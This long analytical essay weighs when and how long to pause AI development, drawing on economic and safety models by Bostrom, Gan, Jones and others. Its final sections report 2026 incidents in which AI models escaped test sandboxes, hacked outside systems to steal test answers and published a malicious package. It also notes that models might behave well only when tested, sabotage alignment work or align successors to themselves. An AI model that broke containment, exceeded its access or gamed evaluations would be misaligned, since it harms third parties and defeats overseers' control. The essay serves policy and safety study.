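Americans typically value a year of life at around $250,000, about six times what the average person consumes in a year. If another year of AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk, it is worthwhile as long as that multiple is below ten, the ratio of growth to risk. As people get richer, they have more to lose and less use for extra consumption, so the multiple rises and they should eventually stop using AI.

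How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, and people should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4%, and if γ is 3, after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2%. These figures assume that the AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. If the yearly risk is 2%, people should not use the AI at all in any of these cases.

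Jones also considers an AI that poses a single risk when people first adopt it. With γ at 2, the acceptable risk is 4.9% at 10% growth and only 7.1% even with infinite consumption, because unlimited wealth would make a year of life at most one-sixth better than it is today. But if the AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, the acceptable risk at 10% growth rises to 29%. Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. This explains much of why the acceptable risks in Bostrom's model are so high, since nearly all the benefit in it comes from longer lives.

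It is questionable to use a single γ for both people's willingness to move consumption between years and their willingness to risk extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that there is no obvious reason why the two should match. The paper favours a γ above 1, but adds that a few individuals with unusually little fear of risk may end up making the decision, in which case a γ of 1 or less may describe actual behaviour better.

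In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI reduces deaths. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk approaches zero as the discount rate does, because an almost infinite future is at stake. But if AI also halves the death rate, putting more weight on the future can push the acceptable risk above 90%. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and with very little discounting the future with AI counts about eleven times as much as the one without it. In a simpler example, he assumes that the same number of people are born each year and that AI doubles their lifespan. The population then doubles, and someone who adds up everyone's well-being would accept a 50% risk of extinction.

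These high figures apply only if the choice is between using AI now and never using it. If people can wait for a safer version, they can get nearly all of the same future at a lower risk. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling, and that calculations like his apply only after that.

Large spending on safety can be justified without counting future generations. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per head. In the timing models, spending that speeds up safety progress can also reduce the disagreement between the moral view that counts future generations and the one that doesn't.

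### Can faster progress be safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue for faster technological progress for the sake of the long-term future. In their basic model, the danger in any year depends on the level of technology, so faster progress means less time at each dangerous level. For example, if humanity has to pass through a stage with a 0.2% yearly risk of catastrophe, the total risk is about 10% if this takes 50 years and about 5% if it takes 25. Staying at that stage forever would make an eventual catastrophe certain. Going back to the technology of 1924 wouldn't help either, because people would have to survive the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

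They also expect wealth to make people more careful. Poor societies accept dangerous technologies because they badly need the income, while richer ones can afford to give up some consumption for safety. Risk may therefore rise at first and later fall, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high".

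That is a strong argument against halting technology in general, but a much weaker one for launching superintelligence early. The basic model concerns state risk. If developing a technology carries a fixed step risk, developing it sooner only makes the danger arrive earlier, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say the effect of speed on this kind of risk is ambiguous. Their basic result also assumes that everything relevant to safety speeds up equally. In one of their examples, protective measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. Faster AI development could have that effect if safety research does not keep up.

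David Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, has criticised an earlier version of the Kuznets argument. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, he objects that Aschenbrenner's 2020 model makes consumption the source of danger, when new technology is the more plausible source. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model, in which technology raises the danger directly, avoids this problem. But the model still assumes a planner who adjusts safety policy sensibly as the danger grows, which is a poor description of several companies racing each other.

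Thorstad's doubt about astronomical value also matters for timing. If a yearly risk of 0.1% continued forever after a successful launch, humanity could expect to last only about another 1,000 years. Reducing risk by one percentage point would then be worth about ten years of humanity's future, instead of ten million.

### The dispute over Bostrom's choice of view

Bostrom had planned to also analyse the impersonal view in "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence". In a note on the forum version, he says he left it for future work that "might never get done", to limit the paper's length. Haggstrom holds him responsible for this choice, since a misaligned superintelligence could arrive before the second analysis does. Haggstrom cares about future generations and complains that the analysis doesn't account for them.

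A forum commenter argued that the paper's result depends on its moral assumption. If only the welfare of living people matters, and only AI can make their lives vastly longer, then of course living people should gamble nearly everything on AI. The commenter thought the paper should have stated this assumption prominently and shown how much depends on it. Bostrom asked what could be more prominent than the title, which ends with "Mundane Considerations for Existing People". The commenter answered that existing people care about what happens after they die, and that readers could not tell from the title that the model leaves out this concern.

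Bostrom disclosed the restriction, but the commenter is right that readers needed to know how much it matters. In the example above, the restriction shortens the wait by a factor of about 40 if safety improves by 10% a year and n is 0.1%, but only by a factor of about two if safety improves by 90% a year.

Bostrom's second reply was that governments usually take an even narrower view than his paper, giving little weight to people born in the distant future and not much to living foreigners. The commenter disagreed, citing policies on climate change and nuclear waste. The commenter also argued that if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died, almost any politician would call it a catastrophe, although nothing would be wrong with it if only the welfare of existing people counted. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on future ones,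 and often leave future citizens with large debts.

Some evidence supports him. A minister argued in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) that governments are likely to spend too little on preventing extinction, partly because future generations receive much of the benefit. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not judge extinction to be uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. But this evidence shows only that people care less about future generations than about themselves. It doesn't show that they would be indifferent to the end of humanity, which the model assumes.

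Bostrom said that he does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He regards it as one possible "caucus" in a "moral parliament", where several moral views share influence over a decision, and thinks it useful to examine them one at a time. Examining views separately is normal in philosophy and a reasonable defence of writing the paper. It also means that the paper alone is not enough to choose a launch date, because that decision should take the other moral views into account.

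### Caring about children and about humanity

Most people probably hold neither view in its pure form. They care most about themselves and those close to them, but they also want humanity to continue. It is possible to estimate how long they should wait by adding a second term to Bostrom's calculation:

E(t) + B × S(t)

Here E(t) is the expected years of life from a launch at time t, S(t) is humanity's chance of a long future in Binder's model, and B is how much a person values that future, measured in extra years of their own life. In the same example, where a 20% risk falls by 10% a year and n is 0.1%, the best wait is about 1.4 years if B is 140 years. It is about 6.6 years if B is 1,400 years, which makes humanity's future as important to the person as their own life after a successful launch, and about 21 years if B is 14,000 years. These waits all lie between the person-affecting answer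 of 0.7 years and the impersonal answer of 29. If n is 1%, the range is much smaller, and the best wait is about 3.5 years if B is 1,400 years.

A parent who puts a living child first should prefer the wait that is best for the child, which in this example is about 5.4 years if the child can expect another 70 years of life. But the average in Bostrom's model already includes living children and leaves out only those not yet born. A delay would change which children are born, so on a strict person-affecting view, those who never exist are not wronged. Their would-be parents and grandparents exist now, though, and what they want for those children can count as part of B.

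## Is a pause worth more early or late?

The waiting times so far assume that safety improves at a constant rate. If the rate changes, the timing of a delay matters as well as its length. If people can pause for only about a year, they could do so soon, while the most capable models are still well short of superintelligence, or wait until a company has an extremely capable system and must decide whether to release it.

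### Waiting for the real system

Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until somebody could deploy a full AGI. Phase 2 is any further delay that developers choose before deploying it widely. He thinks the length of Phase 1 is hard to influence because it depends on technical difficulty and on investment driven by competition. But company leaders or governments might be able to choose how long Phase 2 lasts.

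During Phase 1, before AGI exists, safety researchers can study weaker predecessors and develop methods that may carry over, but they don't know which algorithms AGI will use. Once AGI exists, they can run it under restrictions, raise its capabilities slowly while looking for failures, and use it to speed up their own research. Bostrom therefore expects a "safety windfall" at the start of Phase 2. He assumes that safety progress will be very rapid for some weeks or months, then fast for about a year. In his model, it then returns to roughly its Phase 1 rate for several years as the easier problems run out, and finally becomes very slow.

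The rates below fit that description but are only illustrative. They show how the risk changes, starting from 50% when AGI becomes available.

| Stage of Phase 2 | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very rapid progress | 3 months | 90% | 28% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 50% | 14% |
| Moderate progress | 5 years | 10% | 8% |
| Very slow progress | indefinite | 1% | |

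In the simple life-expectancy model, it is best to launch once risk falls to 3.4% if it is falling by 50% a year, or to 18.6% if it is falling by 10%. In this example, the risk after 15 months is 14%. That is too high to launch while progress is fast but low enough once it slows, so the best time to launch is when the fast stage ends. The same 15-month pause is best for any starting risk between 12% and 66%. For a starting risk of 80%, the best pause is about three years. The slowdown in progress is the main reason the pauses in Bostrom's tables, which also include discounting and risk aversion, so often last months or a few years.

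An equally long pause in Phase 1 would achieve much less. If risk falls by 10% a year in that phase, 15 extra months would reduce it only from 50% to 44%.

Bostrom also lets the decision-maker shorten Phase 1 and finds that this is often best. In one case, AGI would take five years by default, but the best launch date is 1.3 years away. In others, it is best to hurry to AGI and then pause, because a month's delay leads to the same number of deaths in either phase but reduces the risk far more in Phase 2.

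In the model, researchers who reach AGI after one year get the same burst of progress as researchers who have had five years to build tools and train staff. If the burst depends on that preparation, reaching AGI sooner would make it smaller.

The length of the pause is also less certain than its timing. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, uses a more realistic death rate of 0.75% a year instead of Bostrom's 2.5%. If we ignore ageing, this lengthens the best pause in the example from 15 months to a little over six years, because it becomes worth pausing through the whole stage of moderate progress. Bostrom also tried letting the death rate fall to its post-launch level as soon as AGI exists. The pauses became only moderately longer at a 3% discount rate, but at 1.5% some became much longer, especially where the initial risk was high.

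Carlsmith expects that a well-coordinated world would hold back superintelligence for several years. He agrees that the first years of delay would be the most valuable, because researchers would solve the easiest problems first.

### Letting test results set the date

The two-phase model assumes that the decision-maker knows how dangerous the system is. Bostrom drops this assumption in a further version. When AGI first exists, the chance that launching it would be catastrophic is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Safety work lowers the true risk, and researchers run a test each time it has fallen by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the true risk at the time, so a system with a 30% risk has a 30% chance of failing.

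The average risk is 50% at the beginning and 40% by the first test. After that test, Bayes' rule gives an estimate of about 24% if the system passed and 64% if it failed. By the next test, the work has cut the true risk by another fifth. The estimate is then 13% after two passes and 56% after two failures. Two companies could therefore start with the same information, pause for the same time, and have good reason to act differently at the end.

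For this reason, people should decide in advance how they will respond to test results instead of fixing a launch date. Bostrom finds the best policy by working backwards through time in steps of about two and a half weeks, comparing at each step the value of launching with the value of waiting for more evidence. Repeated passes lead to an early launch, often within a year or two of AGI, while repeated failures lead to a longer pause. Testing helps in every scenario he tries, sometimes by shortening the wait and sometimes by lowering the risk at launch.

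The gains are small, partly because the tests are crude. If systems don't improve between tests, one with a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe passes three in a row 73% of the time, and one with a 20% risk passes all three 51% of the time. The tests are much better at exposing a system that is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

Testing strengthens the case for a late pause, because in this model researchers can test more often when they are reducing risk faster. They can run a test about every five weeks if risk is falling by 90% a year, but must wait more than two years between tests if it is falling by 10%. The model assumes, however, that dangerous systems fail tests more often. If a system could recognise a test and behave well until launch, researchers would learn little from a string of passes. The policy also works only if leaders are willing to stop when the results are bad.

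### Smarter helpers

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) gives further reasons to save time for the later stages of an intelligence explosion, when haste is more dangerous and developers have smarter AI systems to help with alignment and governance. It criticises rules that simply hold AI research to a fixed share of computing power, because they add most of their extra time at fairly low levels of capability, where it is worth less.

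Carlsmith thinks a pause should mainly make time for this help. Human alignment researchers are few and slow, so a hard version of the problem could take them far longer to solve alone than any pause is likely to last.

Smarter AI models are useful for alignment research only if people can trust them. A model that is good at this research could also sabotage it more effectively, and the AI Futures Project worries that models will align their successors to themselves instead of to people. People have to learn how to detect either problem before they hand over the research, so part of the work has to come earlier.

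The group is confident that strong pacing should begin at about the "Automated Coder" milestone, when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI, and not wait until the last moment. Its members' median forecasts of when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start today. Some think that would clearly be good in expectation, and others think it would be neutral or slightly good.

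### Pausing before the danger rises

Gan makes the best quantitative case for pausing early. His model starts at Automated Coder, so even his earliest pause comes after AI has taken over software engineering. At full speed, the modeled period ends 18 months later, when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In his scenario, a company's computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, 45% of it serves customers, 50% goes to research on more capable AI, and 5% goes to safety research. Capability research raises the level of the best model, F. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S. The hazard, which is the rate at which catastrophe threatens each month, is:

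λ = [h(F) + k(F) × F′] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the state risk of operating a model of capability F, and k(F) × F′ is the step risk of making it more capable, where F′ is the speed of progress. Adding about 0.69 to S halves both risks. Moving all computing power to safety research gives it 20 times its usual share, but knowledge grows only 2.7 times as fast because extra computing power has diminishing returns.

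Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives a total of 1.39 at full speed, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. A month's pause lowers this total by about:

m × A − w

In this formula, m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of keeping the current model in use for another month. At the start, with the usual effort on safety, m is 0.086, A is 1.39 and w is 0.002, so a one-month pause removes about 0.117 of hazard. Later, less hazard remains to be prevented and the current model is more dangerous to keep in use, so from about month 16 a pause with the same safety effort does more harm than good.

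Most of Gan's estimates are for a 12-month pause in which the company moves its capability research budget to safety. It then resumes its original development path, a year late. He varies how productive safety research becomes as AI improves, and how much of what is learned early still applies to the most capable models.

| Productivity of safety research at the end | Early knowledge that still applies | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
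|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | 100% | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| 3 times as high | 100% | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | 50% | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| 3 times as high | 50% | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

If research is equally productive throughout and its results keep their value, an immediate pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, and no later start does better. Tripling the productivity of later research doesn't change the best start date, because early knowledge protects people through every later stage. The best start date moves to about month 9 only if both later research is more productive and half of the early knowledge is lost.

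Even month 9 is fairly early in terms of what AI can do. Progress accelerates so sharply in this scenario that by then the models have covered less than a fifth of the distance from Automated Coder to AI that surpasses top experts. Pausing in the best month is also only slightly safer than pausing immediately, with a 27% chance of catastrophe instead of 30%. With no pause, the chance is 75%.

### Where the danger lies

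Bostrom and Gan reach different answers largely because they make different assumptions about where the danger comes from. In Bostrom's model, AI can cause a catastrophe only when somebody launches it. A finished AGI adds no danger of its own while developers hold it back, so the best time to work on safety is just before launch. However, Bostrom also considers cases where AI makes the wider world more dangerous.

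In Gan's model, the danger builds up during development and ends when development does. About three quarters of it comes in the last three months. By the end of a full-speed run, just running the best model carries a hazard of about 0.6 a month, or a 45% chance of catastrophe if that continued for a month. In this model, Bostrom's preferred moment for a pause would be close to the worst possible one.

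Real development probably falls somewhere in between. If a company can lock an advanced system away, pausing at that stage should be fairly safe. But a late pause is valuable mainly because researchers can use the system, and if thousands of copies are running experiments and writing code, some of Gan's state risk returns. The case for a late pause therefore depends on whether researchers can use the system safely while it is contained.

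The best time to pause also depends on whether the danger continues after development. For his main results, Gan assumes that it ends once AI surpasses top experts, perhaps because a system still under control can help align its successors. When he assumes instead that the danger continues, late delays look better, because knowledge gained at the end of development protects people for as long as the danger lasts.

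Even perfect containment would not stop weaker AI systems from helping people make biological weapons. Carlsmith counts this as one argument for pausing earlier, if people pause at all, because defences may not improve as quickly as AI systems do.

### Can a government keep the danger below a limit?

A late pause cannot undo risk that people have already taken. This matters most to a government that wants to keep the danger below a fixed ceiling at all times. Gan uses a ceiling of 0.049 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. If development continues at full speed, the danger exceeds that ceiling in month 13. A pause that starts later may still prevent a catastrophe, but the government will already have failed to keep the danger below the ceiling.

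Gan also asks whether a government could keep such a promise without delaying AI for too long. Operating the final model without any safety knowledge would carry a hazard 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. If all computing power went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the work would take at least 17.2 months.

The scenario allows 30 months, because development takes 18 months at full speed and the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about another year to catch up if American companies halted. Seventeen months of safety research fits within this limit, but the plan may still be impossible, because a company that puts all its resources into safety makes no progress on capability. The calculation is more useful for ruling plans out. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, it takes more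 than 30 months and no schedule can satisfy both limits.

He does find a schedule that works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. For the first 12 months, the company puts all its computing power into safety. By then it has four times as much computing power, so it can follow its original development path with an eighth of the total instead of half. The other seven-eighths goes to safety until development ends in month 30.

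At that lower productivity, the schedule leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years. The loss comes early, since they receive nothing for the first 30 months. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a different schedule also leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, but customers lose only 4.1% over five years.

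A ceiling can favour a later pause. If productivity triples and half of the early knowledge is lost, then with a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month, only a 12-month pause that starts between months 13.5 and 15.8 works. If it starts earlier, the company does not learn enough to protect the final models, and if it starts later, the danger has already crossed the ceiling.

The 75% risk, the 18 months and the year of permitted delay are judgments by the AI Futures Project, not measurements. Gan bases the productivity of safety research on another of the group's guesses, that good regulation could reduce the risk to 40%. He assumes that this regulation works like a 12-month pause at the very start, and chooses the productivity that would bring the risk down to 40%. The large benefit of an early pause is therefore partly built into the model.

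Gan notes that other forecasts of catastrophe are much lower, with medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. The required productivity did not change when he repeated the calculation with risks that low, but he also lowered the ceiling in proportion. His results depend more on how much early knowledge carries over. If half of it is lost, a schedule like the one above needs safety research to be more productive than he assumes.

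### Overhang

A pause may make progress faster once it ends, because companies may keep buying chips and researchers may keep finding more efficient methods during the pause, which builds up an overhang.

Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire, partly because society would have less chance to learn from weaker systems. In the worst case, the pause would last until people could run dangerous models on consumer hardware and governments could no longer control them. The AI Futures Project worries mainly about international agreements, which could last for years and leave much computing power unused for AI development.

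Suppose a company pauses for 12 months at Automated Coder while its computing power keeps growing, and then returns half of that computing power to capability research. By Gan's equations, the remaining development takes about 11.2 months instead of 18. The company gains 12 months early but loses about 6.8 later, so the final date is delayed by only 5.2 months. If safety research gets the same effort throughout, the pause is worthwhile only when a later month is worth less than about 1.8 early ones.

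Moving faster is not necessarily more dangerous. Gan finds that this pause would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 70% even if safety research achieved nothing, because the company would spend the extra year with a relatively harmless model and less time with each dangerous one that follows. A pause that starts after month 12.8 would raise the chance. But Gan assumes that each advance carries the same risk however quickly the company makes it. Many people worry about overhang because a rapid jump would leave too little time to notice and correct mistakes, so the result does little to address their concern.

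Companies do not have to use the overhang, the extra computing power that builds up during a pause, to speed up development afterward. In Gan's 30-month schedule, development resumes at its original pace and the extra computing power goes to safety research, so the overhang makes people safer. This works only if some limit on development stays in force after the pause, when companies may be most eager to make up for lost time.

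Carlsmith similarly argues for a system in which developers have to show that each new level of capability is safe before moving on to it. He thinks it is misleading to imagine a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged. Under his system, people could stop more than once, so they would not have to choose one perfect date. Each stop would still cause delay and might still build up an overhang.

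Better algorithms are harder to control than chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. With a hundredth, it would need about four and a half years. A pause would probably slow research on algorithms by limiting experiments, but AI assistance could speed it up. Carlsmith concludes that a strong international coalition could probably prevent dangerous development for at least a few years, but is much less confident about decades. If the total time available for a pause is that limited, using it too soon could be a serious mistake.

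Pausing late does not entirely avoid overhang either. Less development would remain, but companies would have more computing power to run the finished system when they released it. Bostrom's two-phase model leaves this out because the risk at launch in that model depends only on how much safety work people have done.

### Which work to do first

Extra time early on helps some kinds of work more than others. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that work done closer to a danger is less likely to be aimed at the wrong problem, because people are "nearsighted" about distant dangers. Someone who spends ten years on one way to make AI safe may find that the real systems work differently, that policy mattered more, or that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

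Other kinds of work are worth more early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it sooner wastes less effort. Training, better organisation and political influence improve everything people do afterwards. Recruiting others can multiply the effort available later, and Ord thinks an hour spent on this early could produce a hundred extra hours of work. He guesses that specific technical research might be worth less than a tenth as much if done early rather than late, while growing or redirecting the field might be worth ten times as much. These rough guesses suggest that the kind of work matters at least as much as its timing.

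Some research also has to happen in sequence, so hiring more people at the end cannot fully replace an early start. Ord is least sure of this argument, because he does not know how many years ahead such work has to begin. He also accepts that some technical research is useful early, to show whether a danger is real or to attract other researchers.

In 2014, Ord expected most of the danger from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. He recommended spending about a decade, which has now passed, on direction, skills and growth, followed by more research on specific risks. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Ord's median date for transformative AI is now 2038, but Ord cannot rule out its arrival within nine months. Ord wants governments to hedge against an early arrival while building institutions, treaties and technical methods that may take many years. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026),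 he argues that nobody has enough evidence to be sure of the date. He thinks this uncertainty should affect the whole portfolio of work even more than it affects any one person's work.

Another reason to leave some questions until later is that AI may be able to research them. *Which questions can't we punt*, from the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that if there is a 90% chance that AI will eventually do a great deal of work on a question, early work on it by people is worth only about a tenth of what it would be otherwise. If the chance is 50%, early work is worth half as much. Some questions may still deserve early work because they are so much more important than others, especially if people need the answers to use AI researchers safely.

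### What would settle it

Nobody has measured the quantities that matter most in choosing between an early and a late pause. These include how much faster safety research would go with the advanced system available and how much of the earlier research would still apply to it. They also include how dangerous it is to keep that system running while people study it, how long the danger lasts after development ends, and how many later months an early pause would lose to overhang.

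The answer also depends on whether a planned late pause would happen. The AI Futures Project warns that a government could change its mind, or that AI might already have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agreed it had reached the chosen one. The group thinks an early pause would set a precedent and give officials practice, but Bostrom fears that people would decide it had been pointless and refuse a second one when it mattered.

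If people can have only one pause, we can use the models to estimate how likely a late pause must be for waiting to be better. In the case from Gan that most favours waiting, an immediate pause cuts the risk by 44.8 points and a pause at month 9 cuts it by 47.9, so waiting is better only if the later pause is more than about 94% likely to happen. With the illustrative rates used above for Bostrom's model, 15 months of pause cut the risk by 6 points before AGI and by 36 points after it, so waiting is better if the late pause is more than about 17% likely to happen.

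## How much evidence of danger should be required before acting?

Any decision to restrain AI rests on incomplete evidence, because nobody has yet built the systems that would be most dangerous. Governments that act early may impose restrictions that turn out to be unnecessary, but if they wait for proof, it may come too late to use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma", according to One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma*. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, a review of the science requested by the countries that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley. It makes no specific policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* points out, so it leaves open how much evidence is enough.

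In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is young, but don't yet know what is wrong with it. By the time they find out, industries and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. One of his examples is an early British commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. Collingridge advised preferring choices that people can easily correct later. That advice is hard to apply to superintelligence, because a failed launch might be impossible to correct.

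### The value of keeping options open

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, showed that delaying an irreversible choice can be worthwhile even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Suppose a dam has a 60% chance of bringing benefits of 10 and a 40% chance of causing damage of 10. Building it today is worth 2 on average. Suppose also that a year of study would show which outcome is true, and that a good dam would be worth only 9 if it came a year late. Waiting is then worth 5.4 on average (0.6 × 9), because nobody would build the bad dam. The extra 3.4 is the option value of waiting.

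If the dam stands for superintelligence, this argument favors delaying the launch. But a permanent ban is also irreversible. If a delay has probability q of becoming a permanent ban, waiting is worth only 5.4 × (1 − q), and building today is better once q is above 63%. Bostrom fears that a pause presented as a brief moratorium could in practice become a ban, either openly or through endless extensions.

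People disagree about how likely that is. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that the risk is low, because people are unlikely to forget about a technology if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. The forum writer wolajacy disagrees in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), attributing much of AI's recent progress to a surge of investment that a pause would end, and expects that restarting it would be difficult. But wolajacy accepts that chips would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, so even if the argument is right, it gives more reason to expect a long delay than a permanent loss.

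### When is it worth waiting for a warning?

In the dam example, the study always arrives before any damage, but with AI the evidence might come too late. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a danger that would cause a loss of 100, and that spending 4 on action now would prevent 80% of that loss. Doing nothing leads to an average loss of 10. Acting now reduces the average total to 6, which is the 4 spent on action plus a 10% chance of losing the remaining 20.

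People could also wait and act only if they get a warning. Let w be the probability that, if the danger is real, a warning comes in time. They then lose 24 if it does and 100 if it doesn't, so the expected cost of waiting is:

0.1 × [24w + 100(1 − w)] = 10 − 7.6w

This is less than 6 only if w is above about 53%.

False alarms make waiting less attractive. Let f be the probability of a warning when there is no danger. A false alarm leads people to spend 4 unnecessarily, so the possibility of one adds 0.9 × 4 × f, or 3.6f, to the expected cost of waiting. The table shows how reliable warnings have to be for waiting to be the better choice.

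| Cost of acting | No false alarms | 20% chance of a false alarm | 50% chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 91% | 94% |
| 4 | 53% | 62% | 76% |
| 7 | 14% | 31% | 57% |

A precaution with few downsides is rarely worth delaying, because waiting avoids so little. When the downsides are large, it can be worth waiting for a warning of danger before acting, even if such warnings are fairly unreliable.

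People should often respond to warnings that will probably turn out to be false. Suppose the chance of danger is 10%, and a warning appears 80% of the time when the danger is real (w) and 20% of the time when it isn't (f). About 69% of warnings are then false alarms, but a warning raises the chance of danger to 31%. If acting does 4 units of harm and would prevent a loss of 80 if the danger is real, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 5% (4/80). If acting did 40 units of harm, the chance would have to be above 50%. A rule that companies must report accidents therefore requires much less evidence than a halt to all development.

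### The escapes of 2026

For a warning to come in time, a visible sign must appear before the catastrophe, somebody must notice it, and people must act on it quickly enough. If each of these is 80% likely given the ones before it, w is 51%, slightly too low to justify waiting in the main example. Nobody has measured these probabilities for superintelligence, but several incidents in 2026 tested the same steps on a small scale.

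In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. The models ran in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, they used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages, to get out and break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) explains that they did it to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing which model was behind it, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later.

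There had been earlier signs. In May, OpenAI's agents used Artifactory to communicate with one another in ways the company did not expect, and in early July they compromised it and caused an outage. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that for months OpenAI trained models that had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and discovered this only after the attack on Hugging Face.

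Anthropic began checking its own tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, according to Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*. It found that its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. One model reached a production database, and another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded. Moyo (2026), in *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests*, reports that the incidents dated back to April, so the earliest went unnoticed for about three months. At the recent pace of doubling every four months, the time horizons of the best models grow by about two-thirds in that time.

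The incidents were also hard to find. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) gives the total as six test runs out of 141,006. A random check of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Once Anthropic had a reason to look, it reviewed all the runs and published the results within about a week. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September.

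### What people did about them

Both companies responded mainly by improving containment. OpenAI planned stronger network protections, more monitoring of its models' written reasoning and a central process for handling incidents. Anthropic added real-time monitoring, more secure test environments and stricter controls on training (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests*). These measures are much less disruptive than a pause, so the incidents could easily justify them.

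Some people thought the incidents justified much more. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, demanding that they pause development and threatening action in the Senate if they did not. He quoted their earlier promises to stop if their models became too dangerous to control. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it would halt development of a model that reached a "critical" level of capability until it had strong safeguards. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had just applied this threshold to a model called Astra, had locked the model down, and was deliberately slowing development. But the company did not want an extended pause, and its CEO, Sam Altman, still intended to release Astra soon. A promise like this can lead to real precautions without leading to the kind of pause Sanders wanted.

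By mid-September, several AI chief executives were calling for a slowdown, as TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports. The immediate trigger seems to have been the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) credits the resignation with drawing public attention to AI safety. It is hard to tell how much the incidents contributed to the calls for a slowdown.

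It is also unclear how much the incidents should change anyone's estimate of the danger. Anthropic described its own case as a containment failure, because a misconfiguration had given internet access to models that had been told they had none. *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (Horne, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's case, in which the models broke through the isolation themselves. The OpenAI incident is stronger evidence of dangerous behaviour, although OpenAI says the models were only trying to solve the test. If such an incident is twice as likely when AI is seriously dangerous as when it is not, seeing one should raise a 10% estimate of the danger to 18%. It would have to be nine times as likely to raise the estimate to the 50% needed for a measure that costs 40.

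Research on other dangers is mixed on whether warnings change what people do. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents affected American policy. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 helped end a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. But Birkland found that disasters were more likely to change policy when an organised group of experts was ready to press for reform.

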